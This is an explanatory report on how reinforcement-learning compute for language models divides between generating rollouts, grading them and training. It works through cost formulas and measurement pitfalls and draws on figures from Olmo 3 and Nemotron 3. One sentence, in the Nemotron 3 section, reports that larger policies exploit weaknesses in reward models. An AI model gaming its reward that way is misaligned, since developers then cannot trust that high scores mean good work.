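# How Much Reinforcement-Learning Compute Goes to Grading Rather Than Generating Rollouts

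## How a training step divides its compute, and how the grading share is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an attempt, and a grader gives it a numerical score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. A rollout is one attempt, from the prompt to the final answer, including any tool use. All of this runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), except for the simplest graders, and writing, grading and updating compete for the same supply.

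A grader that is a simple rule uses almost none of the compute. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), an account of training Cantonese reasoning models at two sizes, reports 0.003 hours of reward computation over the first 150 steps, against roughly one hour of generation. When the grader is a language model that reads the rollout and reasons about it before scoring it, the share is larger. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of grading as a full inference workload that needs a substantial number of GPUs of its own.

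### One training step

A step begins with a batch of prompts, and the policy writes several rollouts for each. With 128 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, for instance, the grader has 2,048 rollouts to score. The widely used algorithm GRPO then compares each reward with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, although the run has already used compute to generate and grade it. The trainer passes the rollouts through the model again, computes the gradient and changes the weights. Finally, the system copies the new weights to the inference engine, the software that generates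 the text, so that the next batch comes from the updated policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, shows the same loop in code and identifies generation as by far the slowest stage.

The share of step time spent on rollouts depends on the workload. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured it at 49% on a workload with short responses, and they cite earlier measurements of over 90% for long ones. They also warn that grading is not always negligible, because sandboxed tests and judge models can both hold up a step.

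Graders differ a great deal in what they have to compute. A rule-based grader compares the final answer with a known one or runs a program's tests. A scalar reward model reads the rollout once and outputs a number without writing any text. It is usually a language model fine-tuned on people's preferences between pairs of texts, according to the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training from human feedback. A generative reward model (GenRM) is a language model trained to grade, and it writes out its reasoning before the score. An LLM judge does much the same work, but it is a general language model with a grading prompt.

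A rubric grader is an LLM judge with a written list of weighted criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2026) studies a version in which the judge receives the question, the response and a single criterion, and decides whether the response satisfies it. The grader then combines the verdicts by weight into one reward. One of the paper's datasets, made up of science questions, averages 7.5 criteria per question, so grading a rollout takes an average of 7.5 separate judgments.

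### Why reading costs less than writing

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Reading existing text is called prefill, and the model processes all of its tokens in parallel. Generating new text is called decode, and it takes a full pass through the model for each token, with each pass starting only after the previous token exists. In both cases, the model saves intermediate results for every token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process earlier text again.

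Reading a token (prefill) and writing one (decode) take about the same amount of arithmetic, but writing requires more traffic between the GPU's memory and its arithmetic units. The GPU has to fetch the model's weights before it can multiply by them, and one fetch serves thousands of tokens in prefill but only one token for each rollout in progress in decode. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives figures for Nvidia's H100 GPU, which can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Decoding a single rollout with 16-bit weights requires only one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time.

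Rollouts decoded together share each fetch of the weights, but they can't share the KV cache. Each rollout has its own cache, which the GPU rereads in full for every new token, so this part of the work stays limited by memory at any batch size, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains. Prefill therefore uses much more of a GPU's arithmetic capacity than decode does. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) measured over 70% of peak arithmetic on an Nvidia A100 for prefill of more than about 4,000 tokens. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that decode in batches of 64 on an H20, a chip with much less arithmetic for its bandwidth, uses only 12% of the arithmetic when it uses 80% of the memory bandwidth.

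Large batches close most of this gap in well-run systems. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that a node of eight H100s reads 52,300 tokens per second and writes 22,300, a ratio of 2.3. The ratio is 2.9 on the H20 in LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) and 2.0 on the newer GB200 in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025). A training run tests this more directly, because the trainer rereads what the policy has just written. In one GRPO step on 32 GPUs with the training system *DistFlow* (2025), writing the rollouts took 29.2 seconds and the two passes that only read them took 6.5 and 10.1 seconds, so writing took 2.9 to 4.5 times as long as a single reading pass.

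These tests used fairly short texts, and long rollouts probably widen the gap between reading and writing. By Singh's formulas, Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, takes about 8 GPU-seconds to read 30,000 tokens on H100s running at 70% of peak arithmetic. Writing them takes about 1,300 GPU-seconds when the GPUs decode one rollout alone, and about 64 GPU-seconds per rollout in a batch of 64. Larger batches cannot bring this below 44 GPU-seconds per rollout, because rereading each rollout's own cache takes that long. Writing takes less GPU time per rollout in models with a more compact cache (DeepSeek-V2 stores about a fifth as much per token). In real batches, it takes more as a step nears its end, when only a few long rollouts are still running.

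A scalar reward model that reads a 30,000-token rollout therefore needs perhaps an eighth to a half of the GPU time that a policy of the same size needed to write it. The worked examples that follow use one third, which probably overstates the GPU time for grading somewhat when rollouts are this long. Grading's smaller share is also why designers of training systems have tended to disregard the time reward models take. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) treats that time as negligible because reward models only run a forward pass, and *RLBoost* (2025) calls the overhead of such frozen models generally insignificant. Both judgments are safe when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, but when the two are the same size, grading takes about a third of the rollout's GPU time, which is hardly negligible.

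### Counting operations

A common approximation gives the arithmetic of running a model:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The formula covers both tokens read and tokens written. It counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights; Doubleword's *The case for disaggregated LLM serving* states it this way. Training takes about three times as much compute per token, for a total of 6 × parameters × tokens. This estimate comes from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), and MatX's *lifetime llm cost* repeats it.

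The approximation leaves out attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on all the earlier ones. Singh gives the fuller count for a text of *s* tokens, where *P* is the number of parameters, *L* the number of layers, *n* the number of attention heads per layer and *d* the size of each head:

operations = 2*Ps* + 2*Lnd* × *s*(*s* + 1)

The second term grows with the square of the length. For Llama-3-70B it makes up 22% of the total at 30,000 tokens and 55% at 128,000. Adding up the decode steps gives the same expression, so reading a text and writing it take equal arithmetic even with attention included. Leaving out attention therefore largely cancels out when a judge resembles the policy and reads the whole rollout. The other omission is memory bandwidth, which does not cancel because it limits writing far more than reading.

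The grading-to-rollout ratio is grading compute divided by rollout compute. The grading share is grading compute divided by the run's total compute, which includes rollouts, grading and weight updates. The ratio is easier to work out because it doesn't require knowing how much compute the weight updates used.

### A judge reading 30,000 tokens

Suppose a policy with *N* active parameters writes a rollout of 30,000 tokens, and a judge of the same size reads it and writes 1,000 tokens. This example omits the prompt and the grading instructions, which are short by comparison. Generating the rollout takes 2 × *N* × 30,000 = 60,000*N* operations. Grading processes 31,000 tokens and takes 62,000*N* operations, so the grading-to-rollout ratio is 1.03. Training on the rollout adds 180,000*N* operations, which brings the total to 302,000*N* and the grading share to 21%.

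Measuring GPU time gives a different result. If reading a token takes one unit of GPU time and writing one takes three, the rollout takes 90,000 units and the judge takes 30,000 + 3,000 = 33,000, a judge-to-rollout ratio of 0.37. The update runs about as efficiently as prefill and takes another 90,000 units, so grading's share of the step is 15%. In *DistFlow*, the update took 32.6 seconds and writing the rollouts took 29.2, which is roughly consistent with the equal figures used here. The judge-to-rollout ratio rises to 0.53 if writing a token takes only twice as much GPU time as reading one, and falls to 0.16 if it takes eight times as much.

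| Grader of one 30,000-token rollout | Ratio, operations | Ratio, GPU time | Share, operations | Share, GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, same size as policy | 1.00 | 0.33 | 20% | 14% |
| Judge ten times smaller | 0.10 | 0.04 | 3% | 2% |
| Judge of the same size | 1.03 | 0.37 | 21% | 15% |
| Judge ten times larger | 10.3 | 3.7 | 72% | 65% |

The judge's size affects the ratio far more than anything else in the table. Between the small judge and the large one, the ratio changes a hundredfold, and grading goes from a negligible share of the run to most of it. The GPU-time columns assume that time per token scales with model size, which slightly understates the time small models take. The length of the judge's output matters less, though more than the raw token count suggests. When a judge the size of the policy reasons for 10,000 tokens, the ratio rises only from 1.03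 to 1.33 in operations, but from 0.37 to 0.67 in GPU time. A grader that splits its work over many calls may also have to read the rollout many times.

The share depends more on the training system than the ratio does, because systems run different steps around the update. *DistFlow* runs two extra reading passes, which compute token probabilities under the current policy and under a fixed reference model. These passes would add 120,000*N* operations to the example and lower the same-size judge's share from 21% to 15%.

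### Where the models run

An operator can place the policy and the grader on GPUs in two ways, and the choice affects how to interpret a measurement. In a colocated deployment, all the GPUs generate rollouts, then swap in the grader to score them, then train the policy. In a disaggregated deployment, each role has its own GPUs, and the grader can start scoring a rollout as soon as the policy finishes it. Zhao and colleagues find idle capacity in both. Colocated GPUs wait for the last long rollouts of a batch, while disaggregated training GPUs wait for the next batch of rewards. The load on separate reward GPUs also varies with the rate at which rollouts finish.

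Colocation also adds overhead that isn't part of any role's work. In the first stage of the smaller *CantoneseLLM v2* run, waking the inference engine and transferring the updated weights took 0.40 hours, 15% of the total and more than a hundred times as long as the reward computation.

### What the published figures count

Resource use can be measured in elapsed time, accelerator-hours, tokens or money. Gholipour and colleagues point out that these measures are not interchangeable. For example, a method can use fewer tokens and still make the run take longer.

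Elapsed time is the wall-clock time each stage takes, and training logs routinely record it. For a task with an LLM judge, *RollPacker* (2025) reports that rollouts took 71% of the time, rewards 7% and training 22%. Converting these percentages into shares of compute requires knowing how many GPUs each stage occupied and whether the stages overlapped.

Summed judge time adds up the durations of all calls to the judge, including those that ran in parallel, so it can't be used as grading's share of a run's duration. Xie and colleagues report 24.98 hours of summed judge time for an 8-billion-parameter judge in a run that lasted 11.2 hours, which would give a "share" of 223%. Summed judge time is still useful for comparing two judges on the same hardware.

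Allocated GPU-hours are the number of GPUs reserved for a role multiplied by the time the run holds them. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) measures a whole step this way, multiplying its duration by 32 GPUs. Used GPU-hours count only the time the GPUs spend working for the role. The two measures can differ widely. In a training run that *History Rhymes* (2025) describes, the first GPU to finish its rollouts sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. Even used GPU-hours can overstate utilization, since a GPU that decodes at 12% of its peak arithmetic throughput counts as fully in use.

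Token counts don't depend on hardware or software, which is why *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports the number of tokens its policy writes as well as the time in seconds. But a count of tokens written leaves out everything a judge reads, and a count of tokens processed gives reading and writing equal weight. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter in a real run. Its grader estimates the value of each step of a solution by having the policy continue from that point several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. With four continuations per point, the continuations made up 91% of all tokens generated but 73% of training time. The average token outside grading takes more time because the inference engine generates the continuations efficiently in large batches and the trainer never trains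 on them.

The price paid to an outside provider is the least direct measure of compute. Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 for 3,766 verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they used to train a small judge. That price reflects the provider's margin as well as its hardware, and the buyer can't see how much goes to each.

This comparison of the measures uses an invented pipeline with 100 GPUs, of which 40 generate rollouts, 20 run the judge and 40 train the policy. Each step uses 1,000 rollouts like the one in the example, and the judge is the same size as the policy. Each GPU reads tokens at 3,000 a second and writes them at 1,000 a second. Generating the rollouts takes 750 seconds. Each judge GPU works for 550 seconds, mostly while rollouts are still coming in, and grading ends 100 seconds after the last rollout. Training takes another 750 seconds, so the step lasts 1,600 seconds. Each judge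 call lasts 160 seconds because every GPU handles many calls at once. In the last row, the operator drops the judge GPUs and buys the same grading for $0.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written, while the other 80 GPUs rent at $2.25 an hour each.

| Measure | Grading | Whole | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time in which only grading runs | 100 s | 1,600 s | 6% |
| Summed judge time | 160,000 s | 1,600 s | none (100 times the step) |
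| Allocated GPU-hours | 8.9 | 44.4 | 20% |
| Used GPU-hours | 3.1 | 19.7 | 15% |
| Tokens read or written by policy and judge | 31 million | 61 million | 51% |
| Tokens written | 1 million | 31 million | 3% |
| Dollars, with a bought-in judge | $17 | $97 | 18% |

The judge does the same work in every row, but someone could truthfully report grading's share as 3% to make it look small or 51% to make it look large.

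### Overlap hides time

On a colocated cluster, the same work would take 300 seconds of generating rollouts, 110 of grading and 300 of training, if we ignore the time spent swapping models and waiting for stragglers. Grading would take 15% of elapsed time, the same as its share of used GPU-hours. Elapsed time is a fair guide to compute here because the stages run one at a time and each occupies every GPU.

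Some systems overlap the stages of a training step by grading while the trainer makes another pass over the rollouts. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) describes this arrangement for verifiers that need little compute. Asynchronous systems go further and train on one batch while the policy generates the next, but they then learn from rollouts that a slightly older policy generated. Gholipour and colleagues note that the gain in such systems comes from the overlap, not from requesting less work.

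In the invented pipeline, full overlap would let a step finish every 750 seconds. Grading would add no time to the step, so its share in a log of elapsed time would be zero. The judge would still use 11,000 GPU-seconds per step and occupy a fifth of the cluster. If the operator could remove the judge and divide the judge's 20 GPUs equally between writing and training, a step would finish every 600 seconds.

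## Scalar reward models and rule-based checks: RLHF profiles and Olmo 3

Before reasoning models, most reinforcement learning on language models was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a scalar reward model. The standard algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), uses four models. The policy generates the rollouts, and the reward model, a reference model and a critic then process them. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, which the trainer uses to measure and penalise the policy's drift. The critic estimates the expected reward from each point in the text and is trained alongside the policy.

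Of the three models that read the rollouts, only the reward model grades them. Published profiles often combine all three into one stage called "inference" or "scoring", so anyone who treats that stage as grading will think grading takes several times more compute than it does.

### The reward model's part of a PPO step

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *REAL*, timed each model separately. They ran Llama-3 models on H100s, with prompts and responses of 1,024 tokens each. One run used a 7-billion-parameter (7B) policy on 16 GPUs, and the other used a 70B policy on 128 GPUs. The reward model and the critic were 7B models in both. The baseline plan is colocated, so a stage's share of elapsed time is also its share of allocated GPU-hours.

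| Stage | 7B policy, 16 GPUs | 70B policy, 128 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes rollouts | 44.2 s (36%) | 241.8 s (44%) |
| Reward model reads them | 7.3 s (6%) | 12.6 s (2%) |
| Reference model reads them | 7.6 s (6%) | 63.5 s (12%) |
| Critic reads them | 6.8 s (6%) | 12.5 s (2%) |
| Policy and critic train | 49.0 s (40%) | 199.1 s (36%) |
| Whole step, with overhead | 122.6 s | 546.8 s |

The grading share is therefore 6% in the smaller run and 2% in the larger one, and the grading-to-rollout ratios are 0.17 and 0.05. The combined shares of the three readers are 18% and 16%. The reference model, which is as big as the policy, accounts for most of that in the larger run. It has ten times as many parameters as the reward model but takes only five times as long, which confirms that small models use more GPU time than their size suggests.

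A ratio of 0.17 is low for a reward model as large as the policy, because the reward model reads both the prompt and the response, or 2,048 tokens for every 1,024 that the policy writes. If writing a token took three times as much GPU time as reading one, as in the worked examples above, the ratio would be 0.5. In this run, writing a token took about 11 times as much GPU time as reading one.

The speed of the inference engine explains part of that gap. Generating the rollouts took 44.2 seconds with CUDA graphs, which let the GPU replay a recorded sequence of operations instead of waiting for the CPU to launch each one, and 104.6 seconds without them. The reward model did the same work in both cases, but it took up 6% of the step with CUDA graphs and 4% without. Speeding up generation therefore raises grading's share of the step.

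Mei and colleagues built their system to find better plans than the baseline. In its plan for the 7B run, the reward model scores the rollouts in 6.0 seconds on eight GPUs while the reference model uses the other eight. The whole step takes 64.0 seconds, so the reward model runs for 9% of the elapsed time but accounts for only 5% of the GPU-hours, because it uses half the GPUs.

These percentages apply only partly to current training, for two reasons. First, GRPO has no critic. Without the critic's inference and training, the baseline 7B step would take 91.5 seconds, 8% of it for the reward model and 48% for rollouts. Second, Mei and colleagues used random data and made every response run to the full length, so no GPU sat idle while a few long rollouts finished. In real runs, this idle time lengthens the rollout phase and lowers the reward model's share.

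### When the reward model has its own GPUs

*OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B policy on eight H200s. Seven GPUs generated rollouts and trained the policy, and one, or 12.5% of the total, ran a 7B reward model. In the baseline, the reward model starts processing a rollout only after the policy has finished generating it. *OPPO* instead sends the text to the reward model in chunks during generation, so the reward model has processed most of a rollout by the time the policy finishes it. This change alone cut the time to reach a given reward by 17%, from 4,200 to 3,500 minutes.

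If the whole saving came from time the other GPUs had spent idle, waiting for scores, the reward model had delayed the run by at least 700 minutes. One GPU out of eight working for a sixth of the run uses about 2% of all GPU-hours. The reward model therefore accounts for about 17% of elapsed time, 12.5% of allocated GPU-hours and at least 2% of used GPU-hours. Its share of elapsed time is much higher than in the 7B run from *REAL*, mainly because one GPU scored the whole batch while the other seven sat idle.

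A bigger grader takes more time. Sending the text in chunks cut the run time by 23%, from 13,000 to 10,000 minutes, with a 3B policy and the same 7B reward model on eight A100s.

Allocations are harder to interpret when models share GPUs. Mei and colleagues describe how OpenRLHF, an open-source training system, divides its GPUs into three groups. One holds the policy and the reference model, another holds the critic and the reward model, and the third runs the inference engine that generates the rollouts. The second group also trains the critic, so counting all its GPUs as grading would overstate the compute used by the reward model. The third group is idle while the policy trains, so its allocation overstates the compute used for rollouts.

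Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing RLHF Training for Large Language Models with Stage Fusion*, trained Llama models of 13B to 65B parameters on 256 GPUs, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Their system waits until only a fraction of the batch is unfinished (about a fifth worked best), then moves those rollouts to a few GPUs and starts running the reward, reference and critic models on the finished ones. When responses are long enough, all of this processing happens while the last rollouts are still being generated, so it adds no time.

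Generating and reading the rollouts together then ran 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. If the whole gain came from running the readers during generation, they had previously taken 17% to 38% of the combined time. The runs in *REAL* are within this range, at 33% and 27%. In the runs by Zhong and colleagues, the reward model is the same size as the critic, so grading can account for at most about half of the readers' time.

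### Long reasoning with rules as graders

Training for reasoning replaced the reward model with rules on many tasks and lengthened responses from about a thousand tokens to ten thousand or more. *History Rhymes* reports that rollouts took 91% of the elapsed time for a 32B math model and 84% for a 32B code model, both trained with GRPO and a limit of 16,000 tokens per response. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, rollouts took over 95%.

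That leaves 9% for the math model, 16% for the code model and under 5% for the longest responses. These figures are upper limits on grading's share of elapsed time, because they also include the weight updates. Rule-based grading probably takes very little of that time, as in the Cantonese training runs described earlier. Code may be an exception, since running a test suite takes longer than comparing two numbers. That could explain the code model's larger remainder, but so could shorter rollouts. Tests also normally run on CPUs, so they may leave GPUs idle without using any GPU compute.

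The percentages in *History Rhymes* also vary over a run and depend on whether idle time is counted. In one math run on 64 GPUs, the average response grew from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps, so rollouts probably took a smaller share of the time at the start than at the end. Elapsed time includes waiting, and *History Rhymes* reports that GPUs in existing systems are idle more than 46% of the time. If GPUs were idle 46% of the time in both the math and code models' runs, and only during rollouts, then rollouts made up about 83% of used GPU-hours for the math model and 70% for the code model.

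### Olmo 3: rollouts against training

Olmo 3 is a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, released in late 2025. The models come in 7B and 32B sizes, with a Think variant for long reasoning and an Instruct variant for direct answers. Ai2 is one of the few developers that have disclosed how they divided their hardware.

For the 32B Think model, Ai2 used 20 nodes of eight H100s for inference and 8 nodes for training, so inference had 71% of the GPUs. Rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a limit of 32,768, and the training nodes spent about 75% of their time waiting for them. Ai2 had chosen the smallest training setup that could hold the model in memory, and faster training would not have helped while generation was the bottleneck.

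Ai2 estimates that inference used roughly 5 times as much compute as training for the 32B model. For the 7B model, with 7 nodes for inference and 2 for training, it estimates 14 times. The estimate for the smaller model follows directly from the waiting time:

7 / (2 × 0.25) = 14

But the same calculation for the larger model gives 10, twice the published figure:

20 / (8 × 0.25) = 10

A ratio of 5 would require the training nodes to be busy half the time. Ai2 describes a representative run in which a step took 1,000 seconds and the training nodes worked for only 125 of them. With the 32B model's node split, the ratio would then be 20. Inference accounts for 83% of used GPU-hours at the published ratio of 5, 91% at a ratio of 10 and 95% at a ratio of 20. The ratio of 10 best fits the disclosed node counts and waiting time.

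Energy use gives a partly independent check. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) attributes 87% of the energy for the 32B Think model's own post-training to generating rollouts. That total includes a short stage of preference tuning before the reinforcement learning. The paper estimates that a GPU generating rollouts draws about 600 watts, while one in the training group averages 130 to 220 watts because it is idle much of the time. Multiplying these figures by the node counts gives 7 to 12 times as much energy for rollouts as for training, a range that includes 10 but not 5. Energy is still an imperfect proxy for the GPU-hours actually used, since idle GPUs draw power too.

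The 32B Instruct model shows the widest gap between GPU-hours and energy as measures of rollout compute. Rollouts and training each took 50% of the allocated GPU-hours. Rollouts used 3,575 kilowatt-hours and training used 768, so rollouts accounted for 82% of the energy.

All these figures describe the final runs. Morrison and colleagues report that experiments and abandoned runs took 91% to 93% of Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning compute. Grading may have taken a different share of that compute, because Ai2 was still trying out reward designs.

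### Where Olmo 3's judge ran

Ai2 used rule-based checks to grade responses to most of Olmo 3's prompts. A symbolic algebra program compared math answers with the correct ones, and simple functions checked whether a response obeyed the constraints in its prompt. For code, Ai2 ran the tests on AWS Lambda, a cloud service that runs programs on rented CPUs, so this part of grading used none of the cluster's GPUs.

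General chat has no such rules, so Ai2 used an LLM judge for it. Chat supplied 20% of the prompts for the Think models (21,387 of 104,869) and 29% of those for the Instruct models. The judge was Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba the same size as the larger policy, with its reasoning mode turned off. It could read up to 32,768 tokens and write up to 2,048 before giving a score between 0 and 1. For some prompts, it also had a reference answer to compare with.

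Ai2 hosted this judge itself, but the published split lists only inference and training nodes. The judge either shared the 20 inference nodes or ran on machines outside the total of 28. The second is more likely, because in the 32B run each inference node ran its own copy of the policy. The energy figures don't show where the judge ran, since Morrison and colleagues describe the reinforcement-learning stage as two workloads, a generator and a trainer. The shares in the previous section are therefore best read as comparing rollouts with training, probably without the judge.

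A rough calculation shows how much could be missing. In one measurement, Olmo 3's rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens. Suppose the judge reads a whole rollout and writes the full 2,048 tokens, and writing a token takes three times as much GPU time as reading one:

- Rollout: 14,628 × 3 = 43,884 units
- Judge: 14,628 + 2,048 × 3 = 20,772 units

The ratio for a judged rollout is 0.47. If one rollout in five goes to the judge and chat rollouts are as long as the others, grading adds about 10% to the compute for rollouts. For the 32B model, that is the work of about two nodes, roughly as much as the eight training nodes did, since they were busy only a quarter of the time. The grading share would be about 8%.

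This is a high estimate. If the judge received only a 1,000-token final answer, without the reasoning, and wrote 200 tokens, grading would add less than 1%. For the Instruct model, grading probably took a larger share of compute, because the judge graded more of the prompts and the rollouts it graded took less compute to generate.

### Does generation take 80–90%?

A widely repeated claim puts generation at 80% to 90% of reinforcement learning. The measurement that fits this range most closely is the one in *History Rhymes*, whose introduction gives 84% to 91% as typical. That range comes from the two 32B models described above, one for math and one for code, and it is a share of elapsed time. Other runs give quite different figures:

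| Run | Grader | Response length | Measure | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, 7B policy | Scalar reward model | 1,024 tokens | Allocated GPU-hours | 36% |
| Mei and colleagues, 70B policy | Scalar reward model | 1,024 tokens | Allocated GPU-hours | 44% |
| *History Rhymes*, code | Mainly rules | Up to 16,000 tokens | Elapsed time | 84% |
| *History Rhymes*, math | Mainly rules | Up to 16,000 tokens | Elapsed time | 91% |
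| Olmo 3 32B Think | Rules, judge for a fifth | Over 10,000 on average | Allocated GPU-hours | 71% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Rules, judge for a fifth | Over 10,000 on average | Used GPU-hours | 83–95% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Rules, judge for a fifth | Over 10,000 on average | Energy | 87% |

The claim holds fairly well for long reasoning with graders that need almost no compute, when measured by elapsed time, GPU-hours used, or energy. It fails for allocated GPU-hours even in Olmo 3, because the training nodes stay reserved while idle. It also fails for short responses, where Gholipour and colleagues' measurement, mentioned earlier, supports the same conclusion as the PPO runs.

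When rollouts take a small share of a step, the rest can go mostly to work other than grading. In the 7B PPO run, rollouts took 36% of the step and the reward model took 6%, while most of the remainder went to training two models. In agentic runs, where the policy has to wait for the tools it uses, generation can take as little as half of the step, also for reasons that have little to do with grading.

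Rollouts take a high share of compute in these runs, but grading could take more with a different grader. Some pipelines whose graders write out their reasoning give grading as many GPUs as rollouts. Even Olmo 3's judge, which doesn't reason at length, would take a larger share if it graded every rollout instead of one in five. On the high estimate above, it would need the equivalent of nine or ten nodes in addition to the 20 for inference, and the rollouts' share of used GPU-hours would fall from about 91% to about 63%.

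## Nemotron 3: GPU nodes set aside for judges

Nemotron 3 is a family of open models from the chip maker NVIDIA. Unlike Olmo 3's published split, the Nemotron 3 training recipes list the machines reserved for graders as well as those for rollouts and training. The largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token.

Nemotron 3's reinforcement learning uses two software packages, NeMo RL to train the policy and NeMo Gym to run the tasks and graders. When a rollout ends, Gym calls a verification function. If the task needs an LLM judge, this function sends a separate request to the judge model, as NVIDIA's *llm as judge* explains. The judges normally run on a group of nodes reserved for Gym.

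### Nemotron 3 Ultra, stage by stage

NVIDIA first trains Ultra with RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) on math, code, chat, safety and many other tasks. NVIDIA then trains several copies of the resulting model into specialists, called teachers. In the last stage, the general model, called the student, learns to imitate the teachers.

NVIDIA's guide to running these stages, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, lists the default number of nodes for each role. Every node has four GPUs and each role keeps its nodes for the whole run, so a role's share of the nodes equals its share of allocated GPU-hours.

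| Stage | Training | Generation | Gym | Total | Gym share | Gym-to-generation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student RLVR | 64 | 172 | 20 | 256 | 7.8% | 0.12 |
| Instruction-following teacher | 32 | 28 | 20 | 80 | 25% | 0.71 |
| RLHF teacher | 32 | 28 | 20 | 80 | 25% | 0.71 |
| Reasoning teacher | 64 | 54 | 10 | 128 | 7.8% | 0.19 |
| Software-engineering teacher | 64 | 64 | 0 | 128 | 0% | 0 |

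Generation gets 67% of the nodes in the RLVR stage but only 35% for the RLHF teacher. The RLVR share is close to the 71% in Olmo 3's 32B run.

The stages use up to three judge models. The largest is a GenRM that NVIDIA trained from Ultra, so it is the same size as the policy. It reads two responses to the same prompt and scores both. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba with 22 billion active parameters, does general judging, such as deciding whether a short answer means the same as the reference answer. A small NVIDIA model, Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, checks responses for safety.

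The student RLVR stage and the instruction-following teacher use all three judges. The RLHF teacher uses only the GenRM, and the reasoning teacher uses only the Qwen model. The software-engineering teacher uses none of them, because Gym grades its code by running tests.

In its technical report on Ultra, NVIDIA observes that larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller or less capable. Giving the GenRM the ability to reason reduced the problem but left substantial failures, so NVIDIA scaled the GenRM up to Ultra's size. This suggests that developers can't always save compute on grading by using a small judge.

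The RLVR stage and the RLHF teacher both reserve 20 Gym nodes, but their ratios differ sixfold because the RLHF teacher has far fewer generation nodes. An RLVR step has 8,192 rollouts, or 410 per Gym node, while an RLHF teacher step has 2,048, or 102 per Gym node. Rules can grade many of the RLVR rollouts, whereas the GenRM has to judge every RLHF rollout. The reasoning teacher also sends all 2,048 of its rollouts to a judge, but it has half as many Gym nodes. Its judge has fewer active parameters than the GenRM and only compares short answers.

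These ratios count allocated GPU-hours, which may overstate the judges' work. In another pipeline, RollArt, the reward model's GPUs were idle most of the time. The guide doesn't list running times for the stages, so the rows can't be combined into one grading share for all of Ultra's training.

### What runs on the Gym nodes

Gym runs the tools and simulated environments that the policy uses during a rollout, as well as grading, so some of the Gym nodes' time could in principle be spent on rollouts.

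This seems to be a small concern, judging by the software-engineering teacher. Its rollouts rely on Gym more heavily than most, since the policy works inside a software container for many turns before Gym runs the tests, yet the recipe gives it no Gym nodes. NVIDIA runs such sandboxes on the CPUs in its GPU nodes, so environments don't need GPU nodes of their own.

An optional configuration gives more direct evidence. Operators can move the GenRM and the Qwen judge out of Gym and onto separate nodes, so that a crashed judge doesn't disturb training. NVIDIA's example for the RLVR stage has 16 copies of the GenRM and 4 of the Qwen judge. Each copy occupies four GPUs, or one node, so they take 20 nodes, as many as Gym has by default. Gym keeps four nodes, which only have to host the safety judge.

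In this configuration, judges have 20 of the 260 nodes, or 24 if the four Gym nodes count. That is 7.7% to 9.2% of the total, or 0.12 to 0.14 judge nodes per generation node. The default figures of 7.8% and 0.12 therefore seem to be good estimates of the hardware reserved for judging. The GenRM has 16 nodes and the Qwen judge has four.

Four nodes are far more than the safety judge needs. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 8 gigabytes, which fits easily on one GPU, and four nodes have 16 GPUs. The likely reason is a scheduling rule that, by default, requires the number of training, generation and Gym nodes to add up to a multiple of 16. Training and generation take 236 nodes in this stage, so at least 4 Gym nodes are needed to bring the total to 240.

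### Two versions of one recipe

An earlier version of NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, written before the technical report came out, has different numbers for two of the teachers:

| Teacher | Version | Generation | Gym | Gym share | Gym-to-generation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Earlier | 28 | 4 | 6% | 0.14 |
| RLHF | Later | 28 | 20 | 25% | 0.71 |
| Reasoning | Earlier | 60 | 4 | 3% | 0.07 |
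| Reasoning | Later | 54 | 10 | 8% | 0.19 |

For the RLHF teacher, the number of Gym nodes increases fivefold, but the batch size, context length, and number of training and generation nodes stay the same. The earlier guide puts the GenRM on 16 GPUs, which fill the four Gym nodes.

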